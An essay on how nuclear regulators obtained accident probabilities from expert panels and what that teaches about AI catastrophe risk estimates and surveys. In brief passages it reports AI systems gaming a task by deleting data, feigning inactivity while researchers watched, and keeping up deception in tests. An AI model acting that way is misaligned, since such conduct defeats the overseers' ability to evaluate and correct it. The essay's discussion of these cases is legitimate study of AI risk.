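# What disputes over expert-estimated nuclear accident probabilities teach regulators about AI risk estimates

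## How accident probabilities came to be obtained from experts

Nuclear regulators have used numerical accident probabilities since the 1970s, and some of the most important ones came from asking specialists what they believed. Severe accidents, which badly damage or melt a reactor's core, are too rare for records to show how often they lead to a large release of radioactivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and waste repositories, therefore paid analysts to question experts, turn their answers into probabilities and use these to calculate risk. Reviewers, states and scholars have argued ever since about which experts the analysts asked, how they handled bias, how they combined conflicting answers and how much the NRC relied on the results. AI regulators now receive people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, extinction or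 irreversible loss of human control caused by AI. They have no record to count from either, so the nuclear disputes are a useful, though imperfect, precedent.

### A chain of probabilities

The core of a reactor is its fuel, which sits in water that carries the heat away. Fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so if cooling stops for long enough, the core overheats and can melt. The containment, a sealed building around the reactor that is often made of concrete lined with steel, is meant to hold in whatever the core releases. The harm to people outside depends heavily on whether and when the containment fails. Little gets out if it holds or fails late, but an early failure can release far more, before the radioactive material has had time to settle.

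Engineers estimate accident risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists accident sequences and multiplies their frequencies, conditional probabilities and consequences. A committee of nine reactor specialists led by Herbert Kouts describes the method in three levels, in a report that Taylor (1990), *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, sent to the NRC's commissioners. Level 1 produces the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. Level 2 follows the radioactive material out of the core and through the containment. Level 3 models its spread over the surrounding country and estimates the deaths, illnesses and contaminated land. Analysts build the sequences as event trees. Each tree starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and forks wherever a safety system might work or fail, so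 analysts need a probability for every fork.

Take a plant with a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year, and suppose that the containment fails early in 10% of core-damage accidents. Then:

3 in 100,000 per year × 10% = 3 in 1,000,000 per year

Suppose each reactor in a fleet of 100 has a 3 in 100,000 chance of severe core damage per year, and a 10% chance that its containment then fails early. The fleet would have severe core damage about once every 330 years and an early containment failure about once every 3,300 years. The core-damage probability is realistic, since the Kouts committee quoted 3.5 in 100,000 for the Surry plant in Virginia, allowing for operators' recovery actions. The 10% is a round number for illustration. NRC analysts estimated that 1% of core-damage accidents at Surry would lead to early containment failure and another 12% would bypass the containment, for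 instance through pipes that run out of the building. For Sequoyah, in Tennessee, the figures were 7% and 6%.

An error in either factor causes a proportional error in the product. If the true chance of early failure is 1%, the product drops to 3 in 10 million, and if it is 50%, the product rises to 15 in a million. Knowing exactly how reliable the pumps and valves are would not narrow that range.

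### Where the operating data stopped

The evidence behind the links was very uneven.

| Link | Evidence available | Main source of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Something goes wrong (lost power, a broken pipe) | Years of plant operating records | Counted frequencies |
| A pump, valve or generator fails when needed | Component failure records | Failure rates, combined through the plant's wiring and piping |
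| Operators err, or rescue the situation | Some records, few of them from emergencies | Models of human error and analysts' judgment |
| The containment fails after the core melts | Experiments, computer simulations, the damage at Three Mile Island | Largely expert panels |
| Radioactive material escapes | Much the same | Expert panels and simplified computer codes |

The NRC's analysts eventually convened seven expert panels, and the Kouts committee noted that only one of them dealt with events up to core damage. The other six worked on what happens afterwards, including how much of the fuel's zirconium casing would react with steam and make explosive hydrogen, how much of the core would pour out when the steel vessel failed, and whether water could cool the debris. The analysts had computer codes for parts of this, but no validated models existed for the whole sequence. The detailed codes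 cost so much to run that they were used for perhaps 10 or 20 calculations per plant, and at many points in the sequence the analysts simply entered a probability instead of calculating one.

A probability at one of these forks means something different from a pump's failure rate. If a pump fails to start once in a thousand tries, that rate describes chance variation, and an analyst can check it with more tries. A particular building, though, has one actual strength, and a pressure spike of a given size will either break it or not. A 10% probability that it breaks mostly measures what the experts don't know about the building and the spike, which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty. Experiments can reduce this uncertainty, but settling the matter would take a melted core inside a real containment. Safety work aims to prevent exactly the events that would produce the data, as the Kouts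 committee remarked in a passage that Taylor (1991) sent to the commissioners with the staff's replies in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*.

### The first attempt and the criticism

Experts had filled such gaps since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full reactor risk assessment, but the procedure changed in the late 1980s. The NRC was updating that assessment with NUREG-1150, a study of severe-accident risk at five American plants, and issued a first draft in February 1987. The analysts collected expert opinion for that draft informally, without the professional guidance that came later.

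The fullest criticism from reviewers came from a panel under William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, which worked from June 1987 to March 1988. Its members wrote separate sections and did not have to agree, but the Kouts committee was able to condense their complaints into six general ones, the last of which was that the expert polling process was "seriously flawed". Others were that the documents were hard to follow, with many key technical assumptions missing or difficult to locate, and that analysts had relied too heavily on new tools that nobody had properly validated. A reader who doubted an expert's 10% therefore had little chance of finding out what it was based on.

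The NRC's research office decided to redo the work. Its contractors, led by Sandia National Laboratories, revised the models, improved the data, replaced the informal polling and issued a second draft in 1989. The conference paper *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* presents the new procedure as a response to critics of both the first draft and the 1975 study, which had not comprehensively analyzed its own uncertainty.

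### The second attempt, step by step

The replacement was formal expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities or distributions from selected experts. Hora and Iman's *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (1989) set out its principles, including diversity of opinion, complete documentation and keeping the uncertainty in the findings visible. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, by Harper, Breeding and colleagues (December 1990), describes what the expert panels did. On one panel, for example, nine specialists considered six questions about what happens inside the reactor vessel as the core melts.

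Before the expert panels met, the analysts drew up a list of issues. They favoured uncertain questions that could substantially change the final risk estimate, and included a few that the profession was already debating. The experts could add or remove items, although limited time and money kept the list short. The analysts also wrote to laboratories, utilities, consultancies and other organisations to ask for nominations to the panels.

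The panel then met for half a day of training in how to express beliefs as probabilities, which few engineers had ever done. A second meeting followed immediately, to save on travel. Specialists presented the technical evidence on each issue there, so that all the members started from the same facts and understood the questions the same way.

The experts then took the material home and usually spent about three months reading, consulting colleagues and running their own calculations. Some panels met again during this period. At the third meeting, the members presented their analyses to one another and argued about them. The organisers structured these sessions to bring out rival views without pressing anyone to conform.

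After the discussion, each expert met separately with interviewers, one who knew decision analysis and another who knew reactor safety. The interviewers mostly wanted a probability distribution, meaning a range of possible values with a probability for each part of it. One way to get this is to ask for the value that the true quantity is equally likely to lie above or below, then split each half the same way. Another is to ask how likely the quantity is to fall within a given range. The expert also had to give reasons, which an interviewer wrote up for the expert to check. In a few cases the expert did not reply, and the analysts treated this as approval. The Kouts committee reported that many experts had to produce several thousand numbers, along with the supporting documentation.

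The analysts then averaged the panel's answers, giving every expert the same weight. If three experts had put the chance of some failure at 2%, 8% and 20%, the study would have used 10%. Full distributions are averaged the same way at every point, so a lone dissenter's extreme values stay in the result, but with a smaller probability than the dissenter gave them.

The last step carried these spreads through the whole risk model by random sampling. On each pass, the computer drew one value for every uncertain input and calculated the risk. One pass might combine a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 with a 4% chance of early failure, giving 8 in 10 million. Another might draw 5 in 100,000 and 25%, giving about 12 in a million. After many passes, the analysts had a distribution of risk with an average, a median and a range. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution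 into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice, so that a moderate number of passes still covers the extremes. The detailed codes were far too slow even for this, so simplified codes did nearly all the accident-release calculations. For the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, these produced 13,895 different releases, which the analysts sorted into 54 groups before calculating the consequences.

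Harper and colleagues aimed to show the range of risk that follows from the range of plausible assumptions, and did not try to find a best estimate. They warned that experts are sometimes wrong and that the true risk could lie outside the ranges. The term "elicited" also applies to less of the study than a reader might assume, because the project's own staff served as the panel for other important issues, according to the NRC.

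### What the reviewers made of it

The Kouts committee reported on the second draft of NUREG-1150 in August 1990. It said the report was good, called the disciplined use of expert opinion an important advance on earlier methods, and urged the NRC to publish without waiting for more research.

The committee ranked formal elicitation above the usual alternative, informal judgments by individual analysts that are not always well documented, but below both experimental data and analysis with detailed, validated computer codes. It accepted that the analysts had to use expert opinion in some form because certain phenomena were so poorly understood. But it doubted that a repeat of the exercise would reproduce the same numbers, and it listed elicitation, along with the treatment of human error, among the most vulnerable parts of the whole study. It also wrote that even a perfect elicitation cannot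 yield more than the state of knowledge allows. The NRC's standing Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was blunter about the later stages of an accident, saying that "with insufficient information there can be no experts."

The NRC staff agreed that more calculation would improve a risk assessment, but they did not accept that it could ever eliminate judgment. In the replies that Taylor forwarded, they gave three reasons: an analyst runs a code for one specific accident and then applies the result to a whole group of "similar" ones, nobody can fully validate the codes for reactor accidents, and somebody has to choose the model and its settings. This is a fair point, and it somewhat weakens the ranking, since validated analysis of a core melt was partly an ideal. It does not affect the lower half of the ranking. If the number always depends partly on judgment, there is more reason to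 know whose judgment it was and what the reasons were.

The committee expected the cost to rule out anything on the same scale for several years. The practice lasted all the same. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, wrote rules for its use in licensing a nuclear waste repository, and the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, issued in November 2024, extends the advice to technical areas that lack rules of their own. The cases that supply most of the evidence on how well it has worked are these:

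- 1975: the Reactor Safety Study, whose conclusions the NRC later in effect disowned.
- Mid-1980s onwards: two rival studies of earthquake hazard at reactors in the eastern United States, which reached very different results from much the same data.
- 1987 to 1990: NUREG-1150, through two drafts and a final version.
- 1995: a joint American and European elicitation of 16 experts on how radioactive material spreads through the air and settles.
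- 1996: a panel on the chance of a volcanic eruption through the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

### Two kinds of AI risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a probability of AI catastrophe, or of a step towards it, based on people's judgment. Some estimates give one number for the whole catastrophe, as when a survey asks researchers for the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century. Others give a probability for each step of a scenario. A forecaster might ask how likely developers are to build a system able to escape human control, how likely such a system would be to pursue aims its makers did not intend, and how likely the safeguards around it would then be to fail. If the answers were 50%, 20% and 10%, multiplying them would give a 1% chance of all three happening.

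The expert panels for NUREG-1150 estimated only individual steps in an accident. Analysts combined those estimates with plant records to calculate the yearly chance that a reactor would kill members of the public. The nuclear experience therefore bears most directly on AI risk estimates that are also made in steps. A single figure for the whole catastrophe, given without written reasons, is closer to the undocumented judgment that the Kouts committee ranked lowest.

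In the reactor example, the first factor rests largely on operating records, which limits how much bad judgment about later factors can inflate the result. Even if the chance of containment failure were set at 100%, the yearly frequency of a large release from a core melt could not exceed 3 in 100,000. An AI estimate made in steps has no such limit because its first factor doesn't come from counted events. Testers can measure some of an AI system's abilities, but those measurements don't give a yearly frequency.

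## Deciding whether to ask experts for a probability

An agency with no record of past events to count does not have to ask experts for a probability. It can run an experiment or require the licence applicant to run one. It can do an engineering analysis, such as calculating how hot a pump gets in a room full of steam. It can also set a rule that needs no probability, such as requiring safety equipment to keep working at a stated temperature. An agency can choose a different method, including expert elicitation, for each link in an accident model. The Kouts committee accepted that NUREG-1150 needed some expert opinion, but it named two questions that it thought the analysts could have answered at least partly by other means.

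### The NRC's conditions

In its 2024 guidance, the NRC sets three conditions for an elicitation. An agency must have a decision to make, or a model to build in support of one. The available information must be sparse or uncertain. And the improvement in the decision must be worth the cost and delay. The second condition also holds when specialists disagree about whether the data apply to the problem, or when several models fit the known facts.

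An agency that meets all three conditions may still have better options than elicitation. The NRC staff advise against it where analytic methods would handle the uncertainty better, or where a field has too few experts to form a representative panel. They also warn against choosing it just to save money, since a proper elicitation takes a lot of time and resources.

These limits exist because a panel collects and weighs what a technical community already knows. The NRC staff write that the purpose "is not to create new knowledge", and that an agency should collect data whenever it can. Expert judgment should not replace evidence that current methods could produce. If a licensing reviewer finds a gap in a company's case, the staff want the reviewer to ask the company for more information, especially about the most critical safety systems.

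This leaves some room for argument, because the staff also call elicitation a viable alternative when collecting more data is "impractical" but don't define the word. Both questions that troubled the Kouts committee depend on what was practical.

### Pump seals

A pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, has large pumps that push water through the core at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Seals around each pump's rotating shaft hold the water in, and they need a steady supply of cooler water. If the plant loses that supply, the seals heat up and can leak. The NRC's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue 23* puts the possible leak at several hundred gallons per minute from each pump, which could uncover the core under some circumstances.

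Ordinary seal failures were common enough to count. In the NRC's *Issue 23*, a history of the problem from 1980 onwards, the staff estimate that each plant had a failure of some size about every two years and a major one about every 50 years. Records were much less useful for showing what happens when a pump loses all cooling, because few pumps ever had.

The NUREG-1150 analysts took the probability of seal failure from expert opinion. The experts' combined distribution had two narrow peaks far apart, which suggests that the panel held two rival views. In the report that Taylor forwarded, the Kouts committee said it felt "uneasy" about such a large uncertainty in an important quantity that an experiment could determine. It also could not see how anyone would adjust the two peaks for the improved seals that plants were about to install.

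At the Zion plant in Illinois, pump-seal leaks after a loss of cooling water made up 85% of the estimated core damage frequency. The plant's owner, Commonwealth Edison, committed to a more reliable cooling supply, better operating procedures and new O-rings, the flexible rings that close gaps inside the seal. The study's contractor expected these changes to bring Zion into line with the other pressurised water reactors. The owner could therefore reduce the risk without first finding out which peak was right.

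Later tests answered part of the question. The Westinghouse Owners Group reported the results in *WOG 2000 Reactor Coolant Pump Seal Leakage Model for Westinghouse PWRs* (2003), published with the NRC staff's evaluation. Under conditions like those of a total power loss, the old O-ring material softened and squeezed out of place. None of the new high-temperature rings failed when held at the test conditions for 18 or 168 hours. Testers then raised the pressure in steps until rings gave way, and the weakest combination of ring and gap lasted until 1,710 pounds per square inch.

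Based on this result, the NRC staff let an operator set the probability of O-ring failure at zero if it could show that reactor pressure would fall below 1,710 pounds per square inch within two hours. Otherwise the operator had to assume 50%.

The rest of the seal model still relied on judgment. The seal has three stages, and the faces of the second can pop open when hot water flashes into steam. Analysts put the probability of this at 20%, deliberately choosing a high figure because they understood the process poorly. For the first stage, they had data on 24 pumps that had lost cooling without a failure. They assumed a 50% chance that a 25th would fail, which gave 0.5 failures in 25 pumps, or 2%. They converted this to an average of 2.5%, and the owners halved it to allow for the better rings. The NRC staff pointed out that only six of the 24 pumps had gone without cooling for more than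 10 minutes, while the seals need about 13 minutes to heat up fully. The staff accepted the halved figure anyway, largely because the first stage is inherently stable.

In the model that the NRC accepted, each pump has a 79% chance of leaking only 21 gallons per minute. Of the other 21 percentage points, 20 come from the judged 20% probability for the second stage. The staff also found that the seal model used for NUREG-1150 wrongly ruled out leakage for the first hour and a half, when it can start after about 13 minutes.

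The Kouts committee was right that tests could settle something important, but the tests left some questions open, and the NRC had no agreed model for the new seals until 2003. An agency that needed a number in 1990 had a reasonable case for asking experts in the meantime. The two peaks also showed where a test was most needed. The NRC eventually closed the general issue without new requirements and reviewed plants one by one. By then, according to its *Proposed Resolution*, no seal failure since 1980 had leaked more than 100 gallons per minute.

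### Equipment in a failed containment

The NUREG-1150 analysts' treatment of cooling equipment is harder to defend. When a containment fails, the pumps and valves that cool the core may be exposed to hot steam. Manufacturers test this equipment up to a qualification limit, a temperature at which they can show that it works. The analysts used expert opinion to argue that equipment would fail 70 to 80% of the time if its surroundings went above that limit.

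According to the Kouts committee, nobody had explicitly analysed how far the local conditions would heat the equipment. This matters because a heavy pump takes time to warm up, and a machine may keep working beyond its qualification limit, even though nobody has shown that it will. The committee guessed that the analysts had thought a heat calculation would take too long. It would have preferred them to do the calculation, if possible, and then have experts criticise it.

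Unlike the question about the seals, this one could be analyzed without new laboratory work first. If a calculation had shown that the equipment fails only 10% of the time rather than 75%, the estimated frequency of any accident sequence that depends on the failure would have dropped to about a seventh of its value. The committee's preferred order, with the calculation first and expert review second, also makes better use of the experts. Reviewers can object to a particular steam temperature or heating time in a calculation, while later readers have little to check if a panel supplies only the 75%.

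### The case against AI probabilities

Some critics of AI risk estimates go much further than the Kouts committee did. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI at all. Their argument rests partly on the political premise that a government that restricts people because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to them. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify one.

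An inductive estimate is based on how often similar events have happened, as when insurers use records of past car accidents. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the event happens. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They also know from physics roughly what size would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

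That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence here is a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The AI experts' 75th-percentile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful AI might do.

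Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could not make up for weak reasons behind a forecast. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1% and so greatly overstates very rare risks. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another, because the 1% floor affects only one forecast in a hundred and changes the score little even there.

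Those totals depend heavily on the design. If both forecasters answer the same questions and the examiner scores only those where the cautious one said 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that outcome had only a 5% chance if 1% was right. It is still hard to find hundreds of settled questions that are enough like AI catastrophe for skill to carry over. This lack of comparable events is the strongest part of the argument.

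Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that the risk could also be high, and that policies should do some good in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a view about the proper role of government, and it does not follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

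The nuclear panels were in a better position on all three counts because they judged single physical steps and could use experiments and partial computer codes.

### Regulating without a number

Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to the essay in the online publication Lawfare with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures for the risk. Where a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a maximin rule, under which the regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

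Suppose that the worst outcome without regulation is extinction, and that the worst outcome with it is losing ten years of benefits from AI. Maximin then favours regulation whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in ten million. Unless the rule is limited to nontrivial risks, it would block almost anything that could conceivably cause a disaster. A regulator still needs at least a rough probability to judge whether a risk is nontrivial. Tokson relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or something equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers to ignore aggregate survey figures of this kind.

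Tokson also denies that forecasters have nothing to go on. He splits the scenario into three steps and offers precedents for each:

- For the development of AI more capable than people, he points to chess, Go and other areas where machines were already ahead.
- For the failure to align such AI with human goals, he cites a system that learned to sort data by deleting it and another that pretended to be inactive while researchers watched.
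- For the extinction of a displaced species, he cites the rate at which species have died out under human dominance, which is 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

He would multiply the three probabilities, much as nuclear analysts do.

The precedents show that each step is possible, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They are weaker evidence of how likely each step is. A list of systems that misbehaved omits those that did not, so it cannot give a rate of misbehavior, and the step from animal extinctions to human extinction requires a separate argument. Still, dividing the scenario into steps lets an agency look for ways to test each one, as the NRC did with the pump seals.

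### Belief and Plausibility

Some researchers want experts to report more than a probability. Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single figure hides how much the expert doesn't know. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your confidence that a star will come up can be only 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The figure for whether a star could come up is 4/6, because four sides have a star or might have one. If someone asks for the probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

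Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence among the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance, so that the three shares add up to one. He calls the share for catastrophe (the 1/6) the Belief, and that share plus ignorance (the 4/6) the Plausibility. Both terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. He calculates the probability by dividing the share for catastrophe by the sum of the shares for and against.

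| Case | For, against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert who claims full knowledge | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert who claims to know very little | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts could both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25% even though one is describing a well-understood gamble and the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn adds that two groups whose estimates differ 250-fold, 0.1% and 25%, could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and the extent of their ignorance. To identify such differences, he would have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

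The questions are sensible and easy to ask, but the arithmetic that follows is less solid. The third row gives 25% only because Lohn's formula assumes that the unknown 99.6% would split one to three, like the known 0.4%. In a footnote, he compares ignorance to a starting probability of 50%. If the unknown part split evenly, the total would be about 50%. If only 1% of it pointed to catastrophe, the total would be about 1%. The three shares give no basis for choosing among these assumptions.

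Combining experts' estimates causes similar trouble. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another 20%. If the analyst treats the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the analyst treats it as evidence against catastrophe, the Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts asked for a Belief are still trying to quantify the unknowable. He defends the approach mainly as a better way to think and communicate about risk.

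### What a decision needs

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, generally object to replacing probabilities because any decision implies one. Suppose an agency could spend $20 billion to prevent a $100 billion disaster. On average, the measure pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 20% chance of happening. By adopting or refusing the measure, the agency acts as if the chance is above or below 20%, even if it never writes down a number. An agency that follows maximin acts as if the chance were always high enough to justify the measure.

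For the expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0], the choice is clear, since 25% is above the 20% threshold. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is far below the threshold and Plausibility far above it, so the agency has to decide whether more than about 20% of the unknown part points to catastrophe. That is almost the same question it started with. If the agency always acted on Belief, it would almost never act on a new kind of danger, and if it always acted on Plausibility, it would act on nearly every danger that nobody understands. The Bayesian objection, though, only requires the agency to know whether the probability is above or below 20%, not its precise value.

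The ignorance figure is more useful when the agency can wait and learn. If the chance is 25%, paying the $20 billion now is better than accepting an average loss of $25 billion. If research could first show whether the disaster was coming, the agency would pay only in the 25% of cases where it had to, an average of $5 billion, so the research would be worth up to $15 billion. By the estimate of an expert who claims full knowledge, the research would be worth nothing, because only chance remains. An elicited probability distribution can also show an expert's ignorance, as the two peaks for the pump seals did, but a bare "25%" can't.

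Lohn cites two studies that illustrate what AI research can and cannot supply. In one, models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and in the other, they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. An agency can commission more tests like these or require developers to run them. But neither study shows when a model would begin to deceive people outside a test, how society would respond, or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice in a real crisis. On those questions, an agency can only rely on expert judgment or adopt a rule that does not depend on the answers.

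## Writing the question and dividing it into parts

An agency that consults experts has to decide exactly what to ask them. If it asks "How likely is the containment to fail?", one expert may picture a small leak a day after the core melts, while another pictures the building bursting within the hour. They could answer 30% and 2% without disagreeing about the probability of either event.

A usable question names a quantity that somebody could in principle observe, along with the conditions and the time span. For example, an analyst might ask experts how far the pressure in a reactor's containment will rise in the ten minutes after the steel vessel around the core fails, if the water inside is still at high pressure. A gauge on the containment wall could measure that rise. With a question like this, all the experts are estimating the same thing, and researchers who later run an experiment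 know which conditions to reproduce.

Questions about AI catastrophe often concern outcomes that would be hard to verify. A count of the dead could show whether a disaster had killed a tenth of humanity, though people might still argue about whether AI caused it. A permanent loss of human control would be much harder to verify, because people living through its first years couldn't know whether it was permanent.

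### Three faults in the reactor questions

When a reactor vessel fails at high pressure, four processes raise the pressure in the containment. Steam and hot water rush out of the cooling system, molten debris sprays out and heats the air, hydrogen burns, and any water under the vessel boils when debris falls into it. The NUREG-1150 analysts asked their panel to assess the whole pressure rise as a single issue. The Kouts committee criticised them for this in the report that Taylor sent to the commissioners.

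Suppose two experts both predict a pressure rise of 4 bar, about four times normal air pressure. One attributes 2 bar to hot debris and half a bar to burning hydrogen, and the other reverses those figures. An analyst who has only the totals would think they agree. If an experiment then shows that debris adds only half a bar, the first expert's total should drop to 2.5 bar and the other's should stay at 4 bar, but the analyst can't make that correction.

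The committee also complained about how the project staff estimated containment strength under rapidly rising pressure. The experts had considered a slow rise, and the staff extended their answers to a fast one without going back to the panel. If pressure builds slowly, a small crack may let out enough steam to stop the rise, but a sudden surge can outpace the leak and tear a much larger hole. The staff's extension may have been sensible, but the resulting numbers were their own judgment, not the panel's.

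The committee also objected that some experts had to supply several thousand numbers. The total rises quickly when each quantity needs a full distribution for each set of accident conditions. With ten conditions and nine points on each distribution, a single quantity requires 90 numbers. An expert who had to supply 3,000 numbers and worked on nothing else for three months would have had about ten minutes for each, including the reading, calculations and written reasons.

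Addressing one of these complaints makes the other worse. Splitting the pressure rise into four parts would have made the answers easier to check, but it would also have required up to four times as many numbers. A sensible compromise is to split a question when its parts rest on different evidence, and to leave it whole when the experts would only be guessing in more detail.

### How wording changed researchers' answers

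The best-known AI risk estimates come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question, all of which covered human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

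| Cause and time span in the question | Share of respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | About half | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | About a quarter | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups already held different views. A plausible explanation is that people find an outcome easier to believe when the question names a cause. The doubling probably exaggerates the shift, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a modest change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

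The time limit made no difference to the median. The answers alone can't show whether researchers believe that nearly all the danger falls within the next century or whether they paid little attention to the time span.

A question about the pace of AI progress produced a larger gap. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every human occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job. An agency that had commissioned only one of these questions would not have seen the 69-year difference.

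The format of the answer can matter even more. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on an online forum, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of some other events as examples, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Percentages draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 100, while examples of rare events draw them towards much lower probabilities. It isn't obvious which answer reflects what people really believe.

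An agency could therefore ask each expert for both formats and have the expert resolve any conflict. It could also convert the estimates to annual probabilities, which can be compared with core damage frequencies. A 5% chance over 100 years is roughly 1 in 2,000 per year if the risk is spread evenly, and some experts who were content with 5% may want to change their answer when they see the annual figure.

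Differences between separate surveys are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. But the audience had chosen to attend, the survey offered ranges instead of a blank box, its question included a parenthetical "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed between the surveys. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the wording.

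### Who answered, and the newest round

Because only 15% of those invited responded, frightened researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*, from October 2025, gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everybody else.

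The last check is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence against the opposite bias, in which researchers who think the subject is silly ignore the email. A vague invitation helps reduce that bias, but nobody knows how the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

AI researchers give a different impression when the question is open. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and its summary for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. Even if everyone had responded to both surveys, both results could be right, since a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.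 The London question is useful for setting priorities, but its answers don't give a probability.

The 2023 figures have stayed in use for years. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used as its human comparison the 1,321 researchers who had answered the 2023 question that set no time limit. A regulator who quotes the 5% median today is quoting opinions from October 2023, before most of the abilities of current AI systems existed.

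### Naming something observable

To make questions about AI risk more precise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of the world's population. Experts forecast the risk separately for slow and rapid AI progress, and their forecasts implied that it was about five times as high under rapid progress. Because each forecast assumed a given pace of progress, two experts could agree about the danger of rapid progress even if they disagreed about how likely it was.

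The written reasons also showed a disagreement that a vaguer question would have hidden. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any event killed 10% of humanity. They could be quite worried about AI and still give a low probability, because the threshold was so high.

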